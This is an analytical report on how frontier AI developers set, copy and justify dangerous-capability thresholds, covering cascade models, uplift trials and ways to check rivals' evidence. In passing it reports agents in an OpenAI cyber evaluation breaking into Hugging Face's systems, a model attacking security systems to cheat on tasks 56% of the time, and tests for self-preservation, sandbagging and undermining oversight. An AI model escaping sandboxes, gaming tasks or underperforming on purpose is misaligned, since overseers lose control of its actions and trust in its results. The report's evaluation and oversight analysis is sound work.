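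1. Alder has only its own tests to go on. They favour the strict threshold, so it publishes that one.
2. Birch can infer what Alder's tests showed. If its own tests also favour the strict threshold, it chooses strict. If they favour the lax one, the two results cancel out and Birch goes by its own.
3. Cedar sees that both companies chose strict and infers that both sets of tests favoured it. Even if Cedar's own tests favour the lax threshold, they are outnumbered, so it chooses strict.
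4. Later companies know that Cedar would have chosen strict whatever its tests showed. They learn nothing from its choice, so they are in the same position as Cedar and also choose strict.

A hundred companies could agree in this way based on two sets of tests. If each company's tests favor the right threshold 70% of the time, the group settles on it about 84% of the time when companies with evenly balanced evidence follow their own tests, and about 75% of the time when they toss a coin, as in the 1992 model. Twenty-five companies that pooled their results and followed the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

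A well-informed company can make the problem worse by going first. If Alder's tests are even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Birch defers to Alder at once, and the whole group relies on one company's results. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the companies after Birch would be better off if Alder's tests were slightly less accurate than theirs, because Birch would then use its own results. Anthropic published the first safety framework, so a company that considered Anthropic the most careful developer would have had the same reason to follow it that Birch has to follow Alder.

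Cascades are also easy to break, since they rest on little evidence. In the model, one public result can make the next company use its own tests again, even if that result is less informative than a single company's private tests. Publishing numerical thresholds would also help, because small differences in people's evidence usually affect their choices when they can choose from a continuous range, according to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues. A developer that set its limit at five percentage points of uplift would therefore reveal more about its findings than one that adopted the word "significant".

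The history of safety frameworks only partly fits this model. One company published first and the others followed, but OpenAI and Anthropic picked different baselines for biology, and Anthropic later dropped cyber attack from its policy while its main competitors kept it. The companies evidently used their own judgement on these points. A cascade is a more plausible explanation for features that most of them share, such as measuring biological danger by how much a model helps non-experts, though the companies may each have seen the same good reasons for choosing them.

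### Why organisations imitate one another

In the cascade model, companies copy because they want the right answer. Organisations also become alike for other reasons, which DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, group into coercive, mimetic and normative processes. Coercive processes include government mandates, such as California's requirement that large developers publish their thresholds. In mimetic processes, organisations model themselves on others that they consider more legitimate or successful. Normative processes work through the professions, for example when organisations hire people with similar training who approach problems in similar ways.

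DiMaggio and Powell link imitation to unclear goals and poorly understood technology. Developers setting thresholds face both, since they haven't agreed on how much risk is acceptable and have little experience of how models contribute to catastrophes. Copying a respected competitor is an understandable response, and it gives the company a precedent to cite if regulators or journalists ask why it chose its threshold.

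Imitation would be more informative if companies copied what had worked. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, an empirical study, found that uncertainty led organisations to copy common practices and, to some extent, the practices of organisations with particular traits. Uncertainty did not lead them to copy practices that had produced good outcomes, and they kept copying on that basis only when the outcomes were highly visible. When a threshold prevents an attack, there is no visible event, so developers have few outcomes to learn from, and a threshold could spread widely without anyone finding out whether it works.

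### Other ways to choose whom to trust

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts, of which agreement among other experts is only one.

One way for a novice to judge between experts is to compare their arguments. The novice may not understand the technical claims but can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. A small developer could check whether a competitor has replied to specific criticisms of its tests.

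Ratings and credentials are another kind of evidence, but they are less useful here because raters disagree with one another, as SaferAI and AI Lab Watch did about Meta and Google DeepMind.

A novice can also examine each expert's interests, since someone with a reason to lie or exaggerate deserves less trust. This helps less when all the experts have similar interests, or when a whole field shares a bias. Frontier developers mostly sell competing versions of the same product, so they have similar interests on many questions.

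Goldman thinks past track records may be the best evidence. An ordinary person can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can easily check, on the day, whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Developers can't build a track record of predicting catastrophes, but they make smaller predictions that outsiders can check later. For example, a company may report that a model is below its threshold, and someone else may then find the dangerous ability through better elicitation. If this happens repeatedly, other developers have good reason to discount that company's findings, however many competitors agree with them.

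### The factual part and the value part

All these methods are ways of finding correct answers, but part of a threshold may not have one. Developers setting a threshold judge what a model enables, which is a question of fact, and how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of value. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with correct answers, and *Jury Theorems* acknowledges that it is controversial whether questions of value have them.

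Two developers might agree that releasing a model would add a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. They could still disagree about whether to release the model, and no further test would settle the matter. Anterola and colleagues derive common thresholds for biology and cyber attack from expected harm, which helps to separate estimating the harm from deciding how much of it to accept.

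Agreement among developers is much weaker evidence on the value judgement of how much risk to accept. Developers earn money from releasing models, while most of the people an attack would kill have no say in the decision. If six developers agreed that one expected death a year was acceptable, they would mainly have shown what level of risk suits companies like themselves. Developers do know relevant facts, such as what safeguards cost and how users benefit from a model, but they can give these facts to governments and the public without also deciding how much risk to accept.

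Words such as "significant" make it hard to separate a developer's estimate of harm from its judgement about how much harm to tolerate. A developer that treats only significant help as dangerous may believe that lesser help does no harm, or that it does some harm but is worth tolerating. A competitor that adopts the word can't tell which view it is endorsing.

### Does agreement count for more when it costs money?

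Commercial interests can distort the factual judgement too. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader would be right to take more notice when a company-funded study reached an unfavourable conclusion.

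Developers' agreement on a strict threshold should count for more than their agreement on a lax one, because a strict threshold can delay their products. Suppose a developer supports a strict threshold 70% of the time when one is needed and 10% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise supports a lax one. Its support for a strict threshold then has a likelihood ratio of 7 (0.7/0.1) in favor of a strict threshold being needed, while its support for a lax threshold has a ratio of only 3 (0.9/0.3) in favor of a lax one being enough.

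But strict rules can also be profitable. A large developer with secure data centres and a biosecurity team may lose little from a demanding threshold, while a new company or a publisher of open weights might be unable to comply. Some critics accuse the leading laboratories of forming a cartel. A company that calls its own model dangerous may also be advertising how capable the model is. If such motives led the developer to support a strict threshold half the time even when one wasn't needed, the ratio would fall from 7 to 1.4. Its support for a lax threshold, with a ratio of about 1.7, would then be slightly stronger evidence than its support for a strict one.

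Whether strictness deserves extra weight therefore depends on whom it burdens. Agreement is more convincing if the rule burdens its supporters at least as much as their rivals, if it binds them now, and if they follow it when nobody else does. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to hold up some of its own research on Astra did not restrict any competitor. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but little evidence of whether it had put its Critical threshold at the right level.

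Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research is harder to interpret. It could hurt the company by bringing closer scrutiny. But Anthropic made the announcement in a stock-market filing, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks and investors may welcome news of rapid progress.

### Signs that developers judged independently

One way to apply Goldman's condition for giving weight to a second expert is to ask whether one developer would have noticed if the other had put its threshold in the wrong place. Outsiders can rarely answer this directly, but they can look for signs.

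The most useful sign that agreement supports a threshold is that the developers collected separate data. A developer that ran its own trial, with its own participants, could have contradicted its competitor's result, but citing the competitor's trial doesn't test that result. Outsiders should trace each result to its source, because three companies that rely on the same expert panel have one piece of evidence between them.

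Different methods protect against errors that separate data alone would not. If two companies run separate trials with the same badly designed laboratory task, both trials may understate what a model can do. Agreement is more reassuring if one company works back from a past attack, another measures what volunteers achieve in a laboratory, and both arrive at a similar threshold, because the two methods are less likely to share a flaw.

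When a company's dissent is on record, outsiders can see that it was willing to disagree. OpenAI adopted procedures similar to Anthropic's but kept a different baseline, so it evidently didn't accept everything Anthropic had decided. The Forum's consensus statement on biology is also more credible because the Forum acknowledged in it that the choice of baseline remained open. Dissent within a company matters too, because outsiders can't tell a unanimous judgement from one imposed by management if the safety team's objections are never published.

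Finally, outsiders can check publication dates. If a developer published its reasons before a competitor published a threshold, the developer can't have taken those reasons from that publication, though both may have drawn on private conversations or an earlier proposal. The Forum's other members all published their frameworks after Anthropic did, so the dates alone can't rule out that they followed its lead. Internal test results dated before Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 would be much better evidence that a company reached the same view independently.

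## What reasons have developers given for their thresholds?

Developers have published some reasons for where they set their thresholds, but they have written much more about why they think a particular model has reached one. For example, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company strengthened the safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4, but leaves out the details of the threat models behind the company's biology threshold because publishing them might encourage misuse.

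### Seven kinds of reason

Developers' reasons fall into seven kinds, and a single decision often rests on several of them.

| Reason | What the developer claims | What another developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled path to harm | The ability would remove an obstacle that stops attackers | It should test for the same ability if its own users could follow the same path |
| Measured uplift | People did better at a harmful task with the model than without it | A similar model would probably give similar people similar help with that task |
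| Expert judgement | Specialists who tried the model were worried by it | It should ask specialists to try its own model |
| Precaution | The tests could not show that the model was below the threshold | A model at least as capable needs better tests or stronger safeguards, though it may not be dangerous |
| Ease of measurement | A usable test exists | It could probably run the test too, but it has learned nothing about the size of the danger |
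| Legal duty | A law or code requires a threshold | It may have the same duty, though the law may leave the level open |
| Competition | A stricter rule would cost too much while competitors have laxer ones | It can predict what the competitor will do, but not what is safe |

Legal duty is the easiest of these reasons to trace. In a May 2026 document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, OpenAI said its framework also includes practices that go beyond current law. A competitor could learn from the document how OpenAI interprets its legal duties, but would need other reasons to adopt the extra practices.

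### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had not used before, called AI Safety Level 3. They included tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had designed these protections for models that reached its threshold for helping non-experts with such weapons.

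Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Its policy required them for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. After testing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model even without finding that the model needed them, partly to be ready and partly to start improving the protections through use.

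The most direct measurement was an uplift trial, which Anthropic describes in the system card for its Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported uplift as a ratio to the control group's score, which was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. It had concluded from its threat analysis that uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of 5× or more, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would add significant risk.

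Opus 4 was below the lower cut-off, and every participant made critical mistakes, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule the threshold out. The margins of error Anthropic reported, ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, support that caution. If they describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12), a range that includes both cut-offs.

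The trial also could not have shown that a model had crossed the threshold, though it could help Anthropic rule that out. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4× and a gain of 75 points, both below the upper cut-off.

Anthropic's other biology tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
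| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the cut-off |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | One workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the image questions, so passing that test did not set Opus 4 apart. Anthropic considered the scores on weapons questions unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

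A competitor with an equally capable model could reasonably conclude that its model might help people write such plans, but would have much less reason to think that the model would help them carry the plans out. Anthropic itself calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, which also take practical skill, materials and persistence. The competitor also could not tell whether 2.8× was the right cut-off, because Anthropic has not published the threat analysis behind it.

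### ChatGPT agent: precaution as the main reason

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision with less evidence of danger. On 17 July, its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced ChatGPT agent, which could research a question, operate websites and run code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, a level that requires a model to be able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

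In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the company's agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had activated safeguards despite the lack of definitive evidence. These included training the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a weapon, and using other systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review.

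The High rating therefore described how OpenAI handled the model and did not establish what the model could do. A jump in test scores doesn't seem to explain the rating. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, concluded from the system card that the agent performed much like older models such as o3. OpenAI listed broader user reach and terminal access among the product's new risks, but did not tie them specifically to biology.

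*Risky Business*, by the security nonprofit NTI, recommended OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. They could sensibly copy OpenAI in adding safeguards before they have proof of danger. But they would learn little about their own models from the rating, because OpenAI had not established what its model could do.

OpenAI soon made a habit of this kind of precaution. It used almost the same words when it treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology, and it began planning as though each new model could reach High for cyber attack. This gets safeguards ready early, but if a company gives every new model the same precautionary rating, its competitors can't use the rating to tell which models worried it most.

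### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to demonstration

OpenAI first announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. It said it had run evaluations over the previous few days, consulted experts, and reached this conclusion the night before. It published no scores with the announcement.

By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. It reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

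Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

A working cyberattack is better evidence of a dangerous ability than a failure to rule that ability out, because it demonstrates the ability directly and the software's maintainers can confirm the flaw. Developers can't get comparable proof in biology, because they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and must rely on written plans or harmless substitutes.

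Even so, the published examples don't cover the whole definition of Critical. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the first of the definition's two conditions, which requires exploits of all severity levels in *many* hardened critical systems without human intervention, but the examples came from browser software and one operating system. There was broader evidence about a related model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. But the researchers may have guided the model, so the totals don't show what it could do alone.

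OpenAI also had to justify releasing Astra, which it had rated Critical. OpenAI required protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. In tests that tried to get round the models' restrictions on cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI set very hard tasks that the models could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These figures are good evidence that Astra was better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would be sufficient, so they don't show that Astra was protected well enough.

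### What "cannot rule out" depends on

A developer may be unable to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold either because the model is dangerous or because the test is imprecise. Suppose two companies will release a model without extra safeguards only if they are confident that its uplift is below 2.8×, and both measure an uplift of 2×. The first ran a large trial with a margin of error of ±0.3×, so it can release its model without extra safeguards. The second ran a small trial with a margin of error of ±1.5×, so it can't rule out an uplift of 3.5× and must add safeguards, even though the two models may be equally dangerous.

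If both companies instead added safeguards only when a test proved that uplift was above 2.8×, neither would have to act, and the second company would have an incentive to keep its trial small. A developer that borrows a threshold should therefore check whether it requires safeguards until a test proves the model is below the threshold, or only after a test proves the model is above it. If Anthropic had required proof that Opus 4 was above its threshold, its uplift trial would have given it no reason to strengthen the model's safeguards.

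When a competitor adopts safeguards as a precaution, a developer with a similar model has good reason to test it soon, and to apply safeguards in the meantime if the possible harm is catastrophic. But Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, so the competitor's decision is a weak reason to keep safeguards once better tests have shown that the model is well below the threshold.

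### A randomised trial at the laboratory bench

Better tests of biological uplift are possible, but they are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of whether language models help beginners. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and one was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stronger safeguards a month before the trial.

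Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The researchers chose a virus that carries a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

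Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

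The participants' records suggest why the models helped only modestly. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may have lacked the knowledge to notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows technique better than text does.

The trial provides only weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above what they saw. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence. At the usual 5% significance level, it would find no significant effect 64% of the time if the odds had doubled, and 95% of the time if there was no effect. By Bayes' rule, finding no significant effect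 favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a factor of only 0.95/0.64, or about 1.5.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence against very large effects. The top of its pooled interval, 2.62, is not directly comparable with the 2.8× uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable, although it is slightly lower. Anthropic's figure referred to a whole attack, while the trial estimated uplift on a single laboratory task and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If Anthropic had seen the trial in May 2025, it would have had reason to think that its written test overstated practical help. Its precautionary reason would still have applied, because the trial did not rule out meaningful help.

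Developers also cannot set a threshold from the trial alone, because they must still decide whether making success 1.4 times as likely is "significant". Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. The newest were GPT-5, which participants received on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available four days before the trial ended. By September 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since specialised biology models already make fewer errors and people will get better at using them. A developer that loosened its biology threshold in late 2026 because of this trial would be assuming that newer models help no more than these did. The trial is a better reason to run a similar study on current models before trusting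 scores from written tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell some of the models tested, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it harder to switch afterwards to one that gave a more favorable result.

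### Why developers revised their frameworks

Developers have also explained why they changed their frameworks. They sometimes cite new evidence, which other developers can often use, and sometimes a change in their own circumstances, which their competitors may not share.

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 partly because of its experience running its own tests. It finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the models' abilities. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic had also promised to test early enough to leave a safety margin for further growth in capability, but found that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. Other developers could learn from both problems, although a longer interval also means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer.

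When OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 of its safety framework in April 2025, its reasons had more to do with what it wanted the framework to cover. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks. OpenAI planned to handle it instead through rules for its models' behaviour and limits on political uses of its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible.

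These criteria changed OpenAI's coverage without any finding that its models had become less persuasive. A campaign that shifted public opinion could do great harm even if its effects were slow and hard to measure. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, objects that the framework applies only to risks that are specific, named and measurable. OpenAI has a practical reason for this limit, because a threshold that nobody can test is of little use. But a competitor with a workable test for persuasion would have no reason to stop covering persuasion just because OpenAI did.

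Competition influenced the same revision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The rival's release would change how much harm OpenAI could prevent by withholding its own model, but it would not make that model less capable.

Anthropic gave a broader version of the competitive argument in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had always reserved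 the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

This reason is about changed circumstances and applies only to a developer whose pause would leave less careful competitors in the lead. A small company far behind the leaders could pause without affecting the pace of AI development.

Anthropic did have new evidence about its tests. Two weeks before version 3.0, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that it had to rely on more subjective judgements than it would like. It was already writing a separate report on the risk that such models might sabotage its work, and version 3.0 introduced regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models. Evidence that a test is becoming unreliable is a good reason to replace it with a fuller assessment, but a poor reason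 to weaken a promise to pause, since a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous needs to be more cautious.

In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it could still choose to pause. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". A competitor can't tell from this phrase whether Anthropic had learned something new about attackers or had only corrected its wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, a month after version 3.4 took effect, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and AI research.

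OpenAI's changes since July 2026 are the most clearly connected to new evidence. That month, agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards during training. By November OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now cuts its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and monitors every internal use that involves tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

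Version 2 of OpenAI's framework still appears to be the latest published, but other developers can learn from the incident without waiting for the planned rewrite. If they train similar agents in similar sandboxes, they already have good reason to think their agents could escape too.

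## How can another developer check those reasons?

A developer that wants to rely on a competitor's reasons needs to check whether they are true and whether they support the threshold. The table ranks six ways to check this, from weakest to strongest. The ranking assumes that each check is done equally well, since a developer can learn more from carefully repeating one test than from a hurried review.

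| Check | What it can reveal | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the framework with the system cards | Gaps between the tests a developer promised and those it reports | Staff time | Whatever the developer left out |
| Compare successive versions | Thresholds that moved, and how close a model was to them at the time | Staff time | The reason for a change, unless the developer gives one |
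| Repeat the tests | Whether the scores hold up | Specialists, computing, and access to the questions and models | How the competitor weighed the scores |
| Ask the competitor | Unpublished threat models, decision rules and disagreements | Negotiation, confidentiality agreements, time at both companies | Careless or false answers |
| Rely on a reviewer with private access | Mistakes in evidence that outsiders can't see | Weeks or months of work, and some security risk | Whatever the company doesn't show the reviewer |
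| Rely on a full audit | Whether practice across the company matches its claims | The most time, money and access | Deliberate deception, except in the deepest audits |

### The evidence to ask for

For biological and chemical tests, a developer can start from a list that already exists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. Seven kinds of evidence matter most to a competitor:

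| Evidence | What a good answer contains | What another developer can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's skill and resources, the type of weapon, and the abilities that would help | Whether its own model and users fit the same account |
| Test items | At least one question with a sample answer, and whether it is typical | Whether the test resembles a problem that attackers face |
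| Baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications, and the time and tools they had | What "expert level" means here |
| Elicitation effort | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, and limits on time and computing | Whether the model could have scored higher |
| Decision rule | The scores that would rule the ability in or out, and whether the developer set them before testing | Whether the developer fitted the rule to the result |
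| Dissent | Notable disagreements about the results, and how long staff had to interpret them before release | Whether the verdict was close or rushed |
| What would have changed the decision | The results that would have led to the opposite verdict | Whether the tests could have affected the release at all |

The last item deserves the most attention, because a developer can document a test thoroughly even if no score would have changed its plans. In an invented example of a good answer from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five things happen. One is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and another is that testers get round the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A competitor that later saw the results could work out for itself whether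 the rating should rise.

STREAM has two limits as a checklist. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers, so a developer checking Anthropic's uplift trial on Claude Opus 4 would also need to ask how the company recruited and supervised the participants. A developer can also satisfy every criterion with a bad test, as long as it describes the test fully enough for readers to see its flaws.

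### Reading what developers publish

Another developer can learn a good deal from public documents. For example, Anthropic published enough about its uplift trial for a reader to work out that no model could have reached the upper cut-off. But developers often leave out the details a competitor would need to check their reasons.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one company. No company met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation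 in full, and stating what would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons without publishing an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

Missing details can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test when picking one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A competitor with only OpenAI's figures might have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

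Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had taken the harder version. Even so, readers can learn much more about the danger from it than from a comparison with older models. Developers may have improved their reports since 2025, but a competitor can run the same check on any new report in a few days.

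Comparing versions of a framework shows whether a developer moved a threshold, and system cards show whether one of its models was close to that threshold at the time. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. A competitor that finds an unexplained change should ask the company to explain it, and should not treat the change as evidence for the new threshold.

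A developer can also check another company's framework to see whether anyone inside that company has the job of challenging its conclusions. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors. If a company has no such auditors, its competitors have less reason to assume that someone independent looked for flaws in its reasons.

### Testing a competitor's models

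OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their results in parallel that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with two Claude models for comparison. The tests examined how the models behaved in simulated situations, including whether they flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or undermined oversight. In the largest test, a Claude-based agent held more than a thousand long conversations with each model, and another Claude model scored them.

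Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". They judged that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. Every model except o3 was sometimes too flattering. OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's models. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted attempts to get round their safeguards better than general chat models did.

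Rivals can evidently arrange such an exchange. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could test them, and they shared results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. But they tested only models that were already public. Anthropic couldn't run tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its own tools didn't work well with that model's interface. It also warned that its scores depended heavily on its choice of 250 opening prompts, so it avoided precise comparisons between the companies.

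The exercise also focused mainly on behaviour, so it didn't test whether either company had set its biology or cyber threshold at the right level. To check that, a developer would need a version of the competitor's model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, the competitor's own test questions, and the rule the competitor used to turn scores into a verdict. It would also need to match the competitor's test settings.

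OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published their findings, so the findings described models that OpenAI was already replacing. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, called in September 2026 for leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Testing before release would make the results more useful, but a company would have to trust a direct competitor with an unreleased product.

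### Asking directly

Some of the evidence exists only in a competitor's internal documents or its employees' memories. A developer can ask for it, and should ask questions specific enough that the competitor has to look something up before answering.

When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic in 2025, it sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, whether the model had ever deliberately underperformed on a test, and whether Anthropic knew of abilities it hadn't disclosed. It also asked about pressure during training on the model's written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to hide its aims. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been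 negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic's first answer could have been an honest mistake, and a competitor that accepted it without further questions would have repeated the mistake. METR could press further because Anthropic had invited the review. A competitor has less leverage, but it can offer equally detailed answers about its own models in return. It can also ask to quote the answers publicly, because a company is likely to check a statement more carefully if its own staff and customers will read it.

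### Reviewers with private access

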